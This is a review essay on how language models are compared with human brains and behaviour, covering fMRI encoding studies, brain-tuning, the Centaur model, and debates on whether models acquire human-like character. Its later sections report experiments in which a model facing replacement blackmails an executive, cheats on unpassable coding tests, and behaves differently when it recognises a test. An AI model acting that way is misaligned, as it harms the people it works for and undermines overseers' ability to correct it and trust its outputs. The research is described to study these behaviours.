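Kauf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which let information leak between neighbouring sentences. A scrambled sentence still contains the words that identify its passage, so the leak may explain part of the score that remains after scrambling. In one version of the analysis, even random word lists scored surprisingly well, which they attributed to an unwanted interaction between the passage context and their data split. The score for replacing each sentence with another from the same passage is also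 too high, because their procedure left about half of those sentences in place. The finding that meaning matters more than word order is more secure than the exact scores, because Feghhi and colleagues also found that sentence structure added little to word meanings.

Kauf and colleagues suggest other reasons why word order seemed to matter so little. GPT2-XL may partly reconstruct the original sentence from the scrambled one, and fMRI may be too slow to detect the effects of structure. Readers also seldom needed word order to understand the sentences. For example, they could work out from the words "beekeepers", "conserve" and "plants" that the beekeepers conserve the plants. In "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", by contrast, only the order shows who introduced whom. Still, the experiment shows that most of a model's ability to predict these recordings can come from information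 about which content words a sentence contains. The brain and the model could share that information and still combine the words in different ways.

### The same words in different roles

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) used sentences whose meaning depends on who does what to whom. For example, swapping the roles in "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" gives "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which has the same words but a very different meaning. Other versions replaced a word or added details such as a time or place, which changes the words but keeps much of the meaning. The 108 sentences were divided into six groups of 18, and each group used a similar set of words. The analysis included 30 people, who read each sentence up to four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner.

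The researchers used RSA to compare the brain's similarities between sentences with those of four kinds of model:

- *Averaged word vectors* ignore order, so a sentence and its role-swapped version get exactly the same representation.
- *Transformers* give each sentence one vector. The reported result is the average correlation for five of them.
- *Meaning graphs* link each event to its participants, and two sentences are similar if their graphs share many links.
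- *The role model* labels who acted, what they acted on and so on. It then compares the two sentences role by role, using static word vectors.

The important comparisons are the 918 pairs of sentences from the same group. The table shows how strongly each model's similarities correlate with those in the brain's language network and with similarity ratings by 502 other people.

| Model | Language network | People's ratings |
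|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role model | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The correlations are negative because, in this design, sentence pairs with more words in common have less similar meanings. If the brain treats role-swapped sentences as different and sentences with added details as alike, a model that relies mostly on the words will rank the pairs in the opposite order. The transformers relied on the words less than the averaged vectors did, but more than the brain did. Fodor and colleagues preregistered their prediction for three of the four models, and it held.

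Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, most of which share few words, the transformers matched the brain about as well as the role-based model. A reviewer of *When word order matters* noted that one transformer matched the brain better than any other model on this full set. The difference between brains and transformers therefore appears only when the sentences vary words and roles independently, which ordinary text rarely does.

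Information about who did what to whom can be present and usable in a transformer but have little effect on the distances that RSA compares. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any model in the table. GPT-4 was not one of the five transformers, and it also supplied the labels for the role model. The experiment is evidence of a difference in geometry, not that transformers lack this information, and a language model can apparently behave much like people without sharing the brain's geometry.

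Some results make even this difference harder to interpret. The role model's correlation with the brain was only 0.070, and people's own ratings barely correlated with the brain's similarities. Fodor and colleagues point out that the raters compared sentences directly, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. That may explain the mismatch, but it leaves open how far the brain patterns reflect overall meaning. The choice of similarity measure also matters, since the same meaning graphs matched the brain poorly under a different one. Visual appearance is a smaller concern. The meaning graphs matched the visual cortex best, but the ranking of the four models within groups stayed the same after the researchers controlled for similarity in visual areas.

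### Sentences chosen to raise or lower brain activity

A model's predictions can also guide the choice of new sentences. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tried to find sentences that would produce unusually strong or weak responses:

1. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. The researchers averaged the response across the left side of the language network, which gave one number per sentence.
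2. They fitted an encoding model that predicted this number from GPT2-XL's activity. On held-out sentences the correlation was 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.
3. They used the encoding model to predict the response to about 1.8 million sentences from large text collections, and picked the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest.
4. New participants read the chosen sentences along with ordinary ones.

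The sentences with high predictions were often odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." Those with low predictions were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch." The chosen sentences changed the response in the predicted direction, compared with ordinary sentences:

| Order of sentences | New participants | Chosen to raise the response | Chosen to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds mixed together | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
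| Grouped by kind | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The percentages depend on the scan design, and few people took part. But the effect had the same direction in both designs, and the test used new sentences and new people, so leakage between neighbouring sentences can't explain it. The encoding model also predicted the new participants' responses to individual ordinary sentences, with a correlation of 0.30.

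In a further test with two people, the researchers used the encoding model to guide changes to random sentences rather than to choose existing ones. Sentences altered to raise the response raised it by 57%, but those altered to lower it did not. Many of the altered sentences looked like lists of words, and the encoding model had not been trained on such lists. Its predictions therefore held for unusual sentences but not for every string of words.

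Tuckute and colleagues describe this as control of brain activity, and the sentences did cause the responses. However, the researchers manipulated the brain's input, using GPT2-XL to choose the sentences. They found that the strength of the response depended mainly on whether a sentence was well formed and on its surprisal, which is how unexpected its words are. GPT2-XL learned to predict words, so its activity should contain information about how unexpected they are. The brain may respond more strongly to surprising sentences because they take more effort to understand, and a model can predict that stronger response without making a similar effort. The study provides strong evidence of shared information that generalises between people, but little evidence about mechanism, partly because the encoding model predicted only the strength of the response and not its pattern across the language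 network.

### Training a model to match the brain badly

If the properties a language model shares with the brain help it process language, removing them should make the model worse at processing language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) tested this with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

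Each model kept training to predict words in the stories while an added output layer learned to predict the brain recordings from the model's activity. Normally, an output layer's error signal adjusts the rest of the network to improve that layer's predictions. The researchers reversed this signal before it reached the language model, so the added layer kept learning to extract information about the brain while the model changed to remove it. For example, if one unit is active whenever a patch of cortex responds strongly, the added layer will start to rely on that unit, and the reversed signal will then change the unit until it is no longer useful. The researchers scored the added layer by the squared correlation between its predictions and the recordings, so changing a correlation from 0.3 to −0.3 would leave the score the same.

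The control models went through the same training with the brain images in shuffled order, so the images no longer corresponded to the words. Merlin and Toneva compared a model with its control only if the model matched the brain significantly less well than the control did and the two did not differ significantly in how well they predicted words. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, the pairs for six of the eight people met both conditions.

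The researchers then tested the models on more than 200 sets of language tasks. In each, a simple classifier tried to read a property of the text from the model's activity, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. Overall, the controls did better significantly more often. The abilities that suffered varied:

| Model and recordings | Abilities with a significant loss |
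|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning and discourse |
| BERT, *Moth Radio Hour* | Syntax and semantics |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Syntax and semantics |
| Llama, *Moth Radio Hour* | Syntax and morphology |

Syntax is sentence structure, semantics is meaning, morphology is the form of words, and discourse is the links between sentences. For GPT-2, the overall loss was just short of statistical significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings. Results with the other recordings were inconsistent because the training had removed less of the match. When the researchers pooled all the models and recordings, none of the five separate losses was significant. The scoring doesn't show how large the losses were, because it counts only how often one model significantly outperforms another.

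Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model must match the brain to keep its linguistic competence. The side effects of the training allow a weaker conclusion. Brain recordings reflect many properties of text, including word meaning, word length and position in the sentence. A model that loses whatever predicts the recordings will also lose information about some of these properties, and the classifiers need many of them. It would then do worse because it lost information about language, whether or not it ever processed that information as the brain does.

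The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. The text can predict almost nothing in shuffled images, so the reversed signal has little to remove, and the control probably loses less information of any kind. A stricter control would remove another signal that is equally predictable from the text, such as the loudness of a recording of the story. The match in word prediction is also limited evidence, because the researchers tested it only on held-out parts of the same stories, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

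The experiment complements the compression study by Oota and colleagues, in which models lost some of their grammatical ability but kept their brain scores. Together, the two studies suggest that the information that predicts brain activity helps with language tasks but isn't enough to do them.

### Training models towards the brain

*Brain-tuning* does the opposite, training a model to predict brain recordings better. Merlin and Toneva did this by leaving out the reversal while again training the model to predict words. The tuned models beat the shuffled controls on the language tasks in every combination of model and recordings, but those controls had been trained with a reversed signal, which may have harmed them. The tuned models did better than the original models in most combinations and worse in some.

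Neither comparison isolates the effect of the brain data, because the tuned models had also been trained on the stories and the original models had not. A better control would be a model tuned in the same way, but without the reversal, to match shuffled brain recordings. If it improved as much, the benefit would come from the extra training rather than the brain data.

Toneva reports in the essay on model organisms that brain-tuned speech models can predict new people's brain responses to new stories, and that they pick up features beyond word length. Success with new people shows that tuning captures more than one person's noise, but it doesn't rule out confounds such as word rate, because a model trained to predict the recordings will learn anything that improves its predictions. A tuned model also can't show that learning from text makes networks brain-like, because the researchers trained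 the similarity into it.

Toneva helped develop brain-tuning but warns against relying on single brain scores, because a model can predict brain activity "for reasons that have little to do with shared mechanisms". The essay recommends treating language models as biologists treat mice or fruit flies, which are complex systems that nobody designed to test a theory. Researchers would find out what a model computes, then disrupt one part at a time to see which parts its match with brain activity depends on. The word-length experiment did this for a brain area that neuroscientists already understand fairly well, but in less familiar areas it is harder to know which property to remove.

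## Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments, whereas brain-tuning uses recordings of brain activity. Their model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than the original language model did, and better than nearly all of the specialised models that psychologists had built for these experiments. Critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it, and that some of its success comes from patterns in the answers.

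### Turning an experiment into text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning, planning and other topics. The researchers chose only experiments that could be put into words without losing much information, and transcribed each one by hand. Each transcript contains the instructions and then one participant's session, trial by trial.

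In a typical gambling task, a person chooses repeatedly between slot machines and has to learn which pays better. With invented numbers, a session might begin like this:

> You can play one of two slot machines by pressing J or F. Try to win as many points as you can. You press J and get 3 points. You press F and get 8 points. You press

The model then gives a probability for each possible next letter. If the person pressed F, training adjusts the model to make F more likely. Only the choices, which are marked with double angle brackets in the real texts, count towards the training error, so the model isn't trained to write instructions or predict payouts.

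Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They used a method called QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each layer. If X is the layer's input and W its original weights, the output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α sets the strength of the correction and only L₁ and L₂ change during training. In a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million weights. L₁ has 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows, so together they have only about 131,000. Over the whole model, the new weights amount to 0.15% of the originals. Centaur therefore still depends heavily on what Llama learned from ordinary text.

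### How well Centaur predicts choices

The researchers scored each model by its *negative log-likelihood*, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.22, and 0.2 gives 1.61. Giving two options equal probability always scores 0.69. Lower scores are better, and each figure below is an average over all the responses in a test.

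| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For the first test, the researchers held out 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. These differences are small relative to how much scores vary between responses (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by this spread, was 0.20 against Llama and 0.18 against the specialised models).

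The comparison also favoured Centaur because each specialised model used a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person's habits. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

The second test used the *two-step task*. In the usual version, a person picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one. The person then makes another choice on the planet and may find treasure. Suppose ship A makes a rare trip to ship B's planet and the person finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever led to treasure will take ship A again, while someone who plans will take ship B, because it usually flies to that planet. Psych-101 contains the spaceship version but not the magic-carpet version used in the test.

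Psych-101 also had no gambling tasks with exactly three options, though it had some with two and some with more than three. The specialised model did very badly on the three-option test compared with the 1.10 that random guessing would score. But its parameters came from a two-option task, so Llama is the more useful comparison. The researchers had also kept all logical reasoning experiments out of the training data to test Centaur on one. Centaur also did well on six other experiments outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

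Llama's pretraining data might have included some of these experiments. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for this and reports no sign of memorised text. The check covered each text only up to the first human choice, so it mainly tested whether Llama had memorised the instructions.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session, because the model always sees what the person has done so far. In a stricter test, Centaur played on its own, with its choices fed back into the text. In a two-option gambling task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like pure repetition of previously rewarded choices, some like pure planning, and some like a mixture, as with people.

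### Predicting brain activity

Binz and colleagues also fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings of 94 people doing the two-step task with cover stories that Centaur had not seen. Centaur's activity predicted the recordings better than Llama's did. They fitted the encoding models on two blocks of trials and tested them on a third, which limits the leakage between neighbouring trials that inflated the 2021 language scores.

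It is less certain what improved. Centaur had learned to predict people's choices, and a person's brain activity just before a choice probably also reflects that choice. An encoding model could use this shared information even if Centaur and the person arrived at the choice in different ways.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on brain recordings of people reading sentences, the same recordings Tuckute and colleagues had used to build their encoding model. Training on Psych-101 raised the correlation by only 0.007 when they pooled the layers (p = 0.045), and no single layer improved significantly. They included this test mainly to check that training on choices did no harm.

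### Removing the instructions

If Centaur relies on patterns in the answers, it should still predict them when the text no longer describes the task. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, where Centaur stayed well ahead of the specialised models after they had removed crucial information from the instructions. But it might have worked out the task from the text that remained. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

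| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised model |
|---|---|
| Trials without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Trials after a misleading instruction | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

The misleading instruction told the model to answer J every time. In the first two conditions, Centaur also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks. It did significantly better with the full text than in any of the altered conditions (p = 0.006 in one comparison and below 0.001 in the others), so it does use the context. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

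The first two conditions are weak evidence for that conclusion. In one task, participants decided whether to plant various trees, and the text reported how many points each decision earned and how many the other option would have earned. Anyone could work out the aim from a few trials. The misleading instruction also contradicts the rest of the text, since the participants clearly had not pressed J every time. A person asked to obey the instruction would press J, but Centaur is meant to predict what those participants did, so it should ignore the instruction.

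The third condition, which gave Centaur only a list of choices such as "J, J, F, J", is more damaging. Centaur had no information about options or rewards, yet it still beat specialised models on two tasks. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and some prefer one key. If someone pressed J 80% of the time, a model that always gave J a probability of 0.8 would score 0.50 without any information about the task, which is better than the specialised models' overall average of 0.56. These habits are part of human behaviour, but a model can predict them without modelling how people weigh rewards. Beating specialised models is therefore poor evidence that Centaur has captured the thinking a task was designed to measure.

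Habits cannot explain all of Centaur's success, because it had to use the rewards to find the better option when it played the gambling task on its own. Liu and Ding also tested only four tasks, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that they did not address Centaur's predictions in unfamiliar scenarios. Running the choices-only condition on the magic-carpet and three-option tasks would show how much Centaur's success in those scenarios also depends on habits.

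### Predicting without explaining

Even if Centaur used no shortcuts, its predictions would not explain how people choose. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, such as a limited memory whose contents fade, and that Centaur proposes none. A theory should also rule out some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but the method behind Centaur could fit invented data in which they do as easily as it fits real data.

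This is a fair criticism of the method, but the trained model is more selective. In one test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial player with matched statistics with only 35% accuracy. Participants in the original experiment had also found the artificial player harder to predict. So Centaur excludes some behaviour, although nobody can tell from its weights what it excludes or why.

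Orr and colleagues add that people have never done the tasks in the form Centaur receives. In a go/no-go task, for instance, a person must press a key quickly for some signals and hold back for others. The difficulty comes largely from the time pressure, which a written transcript removes. Giving people the transcripts would show whether they make the same choices when they get the same input as the model.

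Centaur also lacks some human limits. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) describes critics who pointed out that it can recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. These failures matter even if Centaur is used only to simulate participants. Musslick (2025) notes that a simulator doesn't need to explain anything, just as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But it does have to reproduce the known effects across many tasks, and Musslick judges that Centaur doesn't yet do this reliably enough.

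Binz and colleagues accept that a theory is still to come. They describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, and suggest examining its internal activity for ideas about human thinking. Their fullest answer to the charge of prediction without explanation is a case study in which Centaur helped them find a simple rule. People had chosen between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers worked in three stages:

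1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices in words. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
2. They turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
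3. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 181.7 for the strict rule).

Suppose the most reliable expert likes product A and the two least reliable experts like product B. Under the strict rule, B always wins by two ratings to one, but under the new formula, A wins if the person gives enough weight to reliability.

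The case study is good evidence that a model can help researchers find an explanation without providing one. Centaur showed that some unexplained choices were predictable, so the researchers knew which choices to examine. But the explanation is the formula, which predicts choices on this task as well as Centaur does and can be understood and tested by a person.

### Matching outputs and the appeal to functionalism

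In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that the case for Centaur assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. If only the outputs matter, a system that makes the same choices as people would count as thinking like them. Da Pelo and colleagues call this inference an "ascription fallacy", because very different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

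The logical point is sound, but it doesn't require rejecting functionalism. In the philosopher Hilary Putnam's classic version, a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, so a functionalist of this kind would also want to know what happens inside Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues compare the assumption to behaviourism, which considers only outward behaviour. Binz and colleagues never state this assumption, and they did compare Centaur's internal activity with the brain's, but calling Centaur a model of "human cognition" invites readers to infer it.

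Matching outputs can be mistaken for a deeper similarity, as one of Centaur's results shows. People usually take longer over a choice when they are more uncertain, and a statistical model of their response times explained 87% of the variance using Centaur's uncertainty, compared with 75% using Llama's. But Centaur's uncertainty is calculated from its choice probabilities, and its own computing time doesn't depend on a trial's difficulty. As Da Pelo and colleagues argue, the result mostly shows again that Centaur predicts choices well.

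They also tried to show that ordinary language models could match Centaur. They gave five models retrieved documents about the rewards in the two-step task, without training them on Psych-101. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). These figures are only roughly comparable, because they estimated the models' probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly, whereas Centaur's score came directly from its probabilities. A more serious problem is that the documents included reward information for the current trial, which participants don't have when they choose. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it, Maverick's score rose to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, almost the same as guessing. The experiment therefore does not show that a general model can match Centaur using only the information available to a participant.

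The researchers' rating of Centaur's mechanisms is also open to dispute. They judged that Centaur met one of four requirements taken from theories of human learning, which was to keep information available between a choice and its outcome. They judged that it failed the requirement to learn from each outcome because its weights stay fixed during a session. But its predictions change as outcomes accumulate in the text, so it does adapt without changing its weights. They also concluded from its design that it doesn't plan as people do, but establishing that would require examining or disrupting its internal activity.

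### Learning new games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the same set of models with both people's behaviour and their brain activity. In the study, 32 people learned unfamiliar video games during fMRI. The games used coloured squares on a grid, and players had to discover the rules by playing. Eight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act, played the same games from text descriptions of the grid. None had special training on the games or on human choices.

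The main measure of behaviour was how many steps a player took before first winning each level. The researchers compared the distribution of these step counts for each model with the distribution for people, using a distance that is zero when the two are identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people, at 0.28, and the least human-like reasoning model was at 0.65. Two systems that learned each game by trial and error were at 3.07 and 3.22 because they needed far more practice.

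The models behaved less like people after they had won a level. People needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some smaller models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning.

Botos and colleagues predicted brain activity by showing the models what each person had seen and using encoding models that also accounted for button presses, the game and level, and the passage of time. They tested seven of the eight models on recordings from 21 people. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, not DeepSeek V4-Pro, was the best predictor in every group of brain regions. In visual areas, correlations were about 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest models and less than 0.015 for the trial-and-error systems. Untrained networks did much worse than trained ones, so the match depends on what the models learned.

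But the match seems to reflect the state of the game more than how people learn or plan. The researchers recorded each model's activity before it produced any reasoning, and cleared its memory between moments. The scores barely changed when they cut the game history to a tenth of its length or added advice about how such games work. A model could therefore score well by representing where things are on the screen, without working out the rules as a person does.

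DeepSeek V4-Pro reasoned over many turns in the games used for the behavioural ranking, but the brain comparison left that reasoning out. Its reasoning might resemble human planning in ways the comparison could not detect. Seven models are also too few to establish that human-like play and brain prediction are unrelated. Still, researchers cannot use one ranking as a substitute for the other, because a model can learn a game at a human pace without being the best match for the brain activity of people playing it.

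Training Centaur on human choices improved its predictions of both behaviour and brain activity, which might seem to support the opposite conclusion. But if the improvement came from information about the coming choice, it is little evidence of how the choice was made. Human-like behaviour is a reason to look for a shared process, and a good test would be whether Centaur's process breaks down in the same way as people's. In the two-step task, for example, people plan less when they have to hold other information in mind, and fall back on repeating choices that were rewarded. Researchers could disrupt Centaur's access to earlier trials and see whether its planning-like choices disappear before its tendency to repeat rewarded ones.

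## The argument from human text to a human-like character

Centaur learned to predict what people choose in experiments. Ordinary language models learn to predict almost everything people write, including complaints, love letters and quarrels. Some writers expect this to give the models human-like motives, feelings or personality. Their argument has four steps:

1. Brains and artificial neural networks are similar kinds of learning system.
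2. Similar systems that learn from similar data arrive at similar internal processes.
3. Human minds produce human writing, so a network that learns to predict the writing acquires processes like those that produced it.
4. Those processes include motives and emotions, so the network ends up with human-like motives or a human-like personality.

Comparisons with brain recordings bear mainly on the second and third steps. The fourth needs evidence about what drives a model's behaviour.

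### The case for a human-like mind

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, defends a version of the third step, arguing that training on data from people gives a network human-like inductive biases, at least to some extent. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some solutions to others when the data allow several. For example, someone who hears a blue cup called a "dax" will usually apply the word to other cups and not to other blue things. A network trained on text in which people use nouns this way could pick up the same tendency. Pope adds that a difference in structure needn't produce alien values. When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of some patients' brains, the patients' values did not become alien.

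In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri extends the argument to values. Viteri thinks that few kinds of mind work well, and that whatever pushes capable systems towards the same concepts should also push them towards similar values, since values are a kind of concept. Octopuses would have needed factories, global trade and cooperation on a huge scale before they could invent transformers, so Viteri expects that octopuses who had done so would have reasonably human values. But Viteri concedes that even large pretrained models are "pretty alien", and that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate well.

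*Time to take AI consciousness seriously* (Hammond, 2026) takes the argument furthest, extending it to consciousness. It claims that efficient learners converge on similar representations, so a model trained on human text should, in the limit, reproduce the process that generated the text, which Hammond identifies with the brain's language networks. Language also expresses emotions, plans and beliefs about other people, so the model may learn those too, and post-training then gives it a consistent persona and a model of itself. Hammond thinks consciousness helps people learn and control their attention, and that systems under similar pressures might develop something with the same role, possibly including subjective experience.

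Hammond says that nobody knows whether any AI is conscious, and accepts that confounds may explain many of the correlations between brains and models. Hammond claims to rely on studies that avoid this problem. One of them is the 2022 podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues, but two reanalyses had cast doubt on that study's evidence for next-word prediction a month before the essay appeared. Hammond also says that models match brains better after instruction tuning, but the evidence on this is mixed.

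### Predicting people and being a person

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, reject the third step. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a language model to an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to know the drunks as individuals, and being drunk herself would make her predictions worse because she might confuse one with another. Repeatedly adjusting her brain to improve her predictions would therefore keep her sober.

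People can predict what an angry friend will do by imagining their own anger, because human brains are alike. A language model doesn't start with a human brain to use as a template. It also has to consider several possible continuations, whereas a simulation of one person would follow only one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the mind behind a model's human-like answers "isn't very human-like at all".

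Drunkenness suits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the actress because being drunk would make her worse at prediction. Other human traits might make her better at it, such as a sense of what people find relevant or embarrassing. The actress also has to predict everyone in the bar, whereas developers now train their models at length to answer as one character. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this training produces a well-rehearsed performance, and that anyone who thinks the actress comes to resemble her part needs a further argument.

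Other critics dispute the second step with a thought experiment about an ideal predictor, which has unlimited computing power and considers every possible explanation of a text. It would learn from the same data as a language model and predict human writing extremely well, perhaps by simulating the writers, but it would not think as they do. A real network can't consider every explanation, so it may have to use some of the same shortcuts as people. Researchers would need to examine its internal computations to find out whether it does.

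The first step does little to support the fourth, because structural similarity is weak evidence of similar large-scale behaviour. A kind person and a cruel one have nearly the same brain anatomy, and a transformer with random weights has the same architecture as a trained one. Shared knowledge is not enough either, since two chess players can understand a position equally well and want opposite results.

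One example helps to separate the claims. Suppose that a model has to continue a letter that begins "This is the third time your airline has lost my suitcase". It will predict better if it represents the writer as angry, because angry customers demand refunds and threaten to complain. It needn't be angry to do this, any more than a novelist has to be. Evidence from inside the model could show any of three things:

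- *A human-like concept.* Some pattern of activity responds to anger in its many forms, including in letters that never name it.
- *A human-like function.* The same pattern changes what the model does, much as anger changes what a person does.
- *A human-like character.* The system has traits and motives of its own that persist from one situation to another.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the concept, and even the function as part of a performance. They disagree with Hammond about what lies behind the performance.

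### Persona vectors

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published much of the relevant research. In 2025, its researcher Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. An automated procedure starts from a written description of the trait and produces two groups of responses, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity in the two groups:

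v = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it

Suppose that three units average 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in sycophantic answers, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 in the others. Then v is (0.6, 0, −0.2). To *steer* the model, researchers add a multiple of v to its activity while it writes:

new activity = old activity + αv

If α is 0.5, the first unit rises by 0.3, the third falls by 0.1, and the answers should become more sycophantic. A negative α suppresses the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait without changing the activity, by measuring how far it points along v.

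*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that instructions, examples in the conversation and training data all shift a model along the same vectors. The vector for evil can be split into narrower features, such as those for insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to examples of these in ordinary text.

Persona vectors are therefore good evidence that a model has human-like concepts that affect its behaviour, but not that it has a personality. Another team computed ten of these vectors, one for each end of five personality traits, so the same model contains a direction for being outgoing and another for being withdrawn. Because v is a difference between averages, it also includes anything else that distinguishes the two groups of answers. If the sycophantic answers contain more exclamation marks, v will partly represent exclamation marks.

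### Emotion representations

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) applied a similar method to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. To reduce confounds, they also removed the main directions in which activity varied in emotionally neutral text.

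The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to particular words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the number in the message to a dangerous dose made the "terrified" vector more active. The vectors' main direction of variation correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since simple word vectors might show the same pattern. Other groups have found similar structure in other models.

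The steering experiments show more than a concept. In one test, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It discovered that the company was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often it tried to blackmail him:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
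| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The blackmail experiment used an early version of the model, because the finished one too often recognised the scenario as a test and did not attempt blackmail. In another experiment, the model had to write programs to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated in about 5% of runs when strongly steered away from desperation and about 70% when strongly steered towards it. In one transcript the cheating model sounded composed, so a representation of desperation can affect behaviour without showing in the text.

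Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions" and say they don't imply that the model feels anything. The term is fair for desperation and calm, but other effects are harder to interpret. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Strong anger also reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

The same study gives reasons not to infer a character. The vectors respond in much the same way to the emotions of the user, the assistant and people in stories, so they aren't specific to the assistant. They also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so they needn't stay active the way sadness does when someone who has had terrible news reads a cheerful sentence. The researchers trained a classifier to detect a more lasting emotional state, but it responded to little recognisable emotion in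 ordinary documents. The model might still retrieve an earlier emotion through attention when it becomes relevant, which would make its behaviour consistent without a constant mood.

So a model probably represents the anger of the person who wrote the angry letter, and the same representation can make the model's own answers harsher. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an actress also uses what she knows about anger to play an angry part. But if the part includes sending emails and writing programs, her acting has real consequences. The comparison with people is less certain. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

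### How post-training selects a persona

If the emotion vectors serve every character equally, something else must make the assistant's behaviour consistent. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. On this view the network needn't resemble a brain, and they stress that its architecture and training are very unlike a person's. They get from human text to a human-like character without using the first step of the argument.

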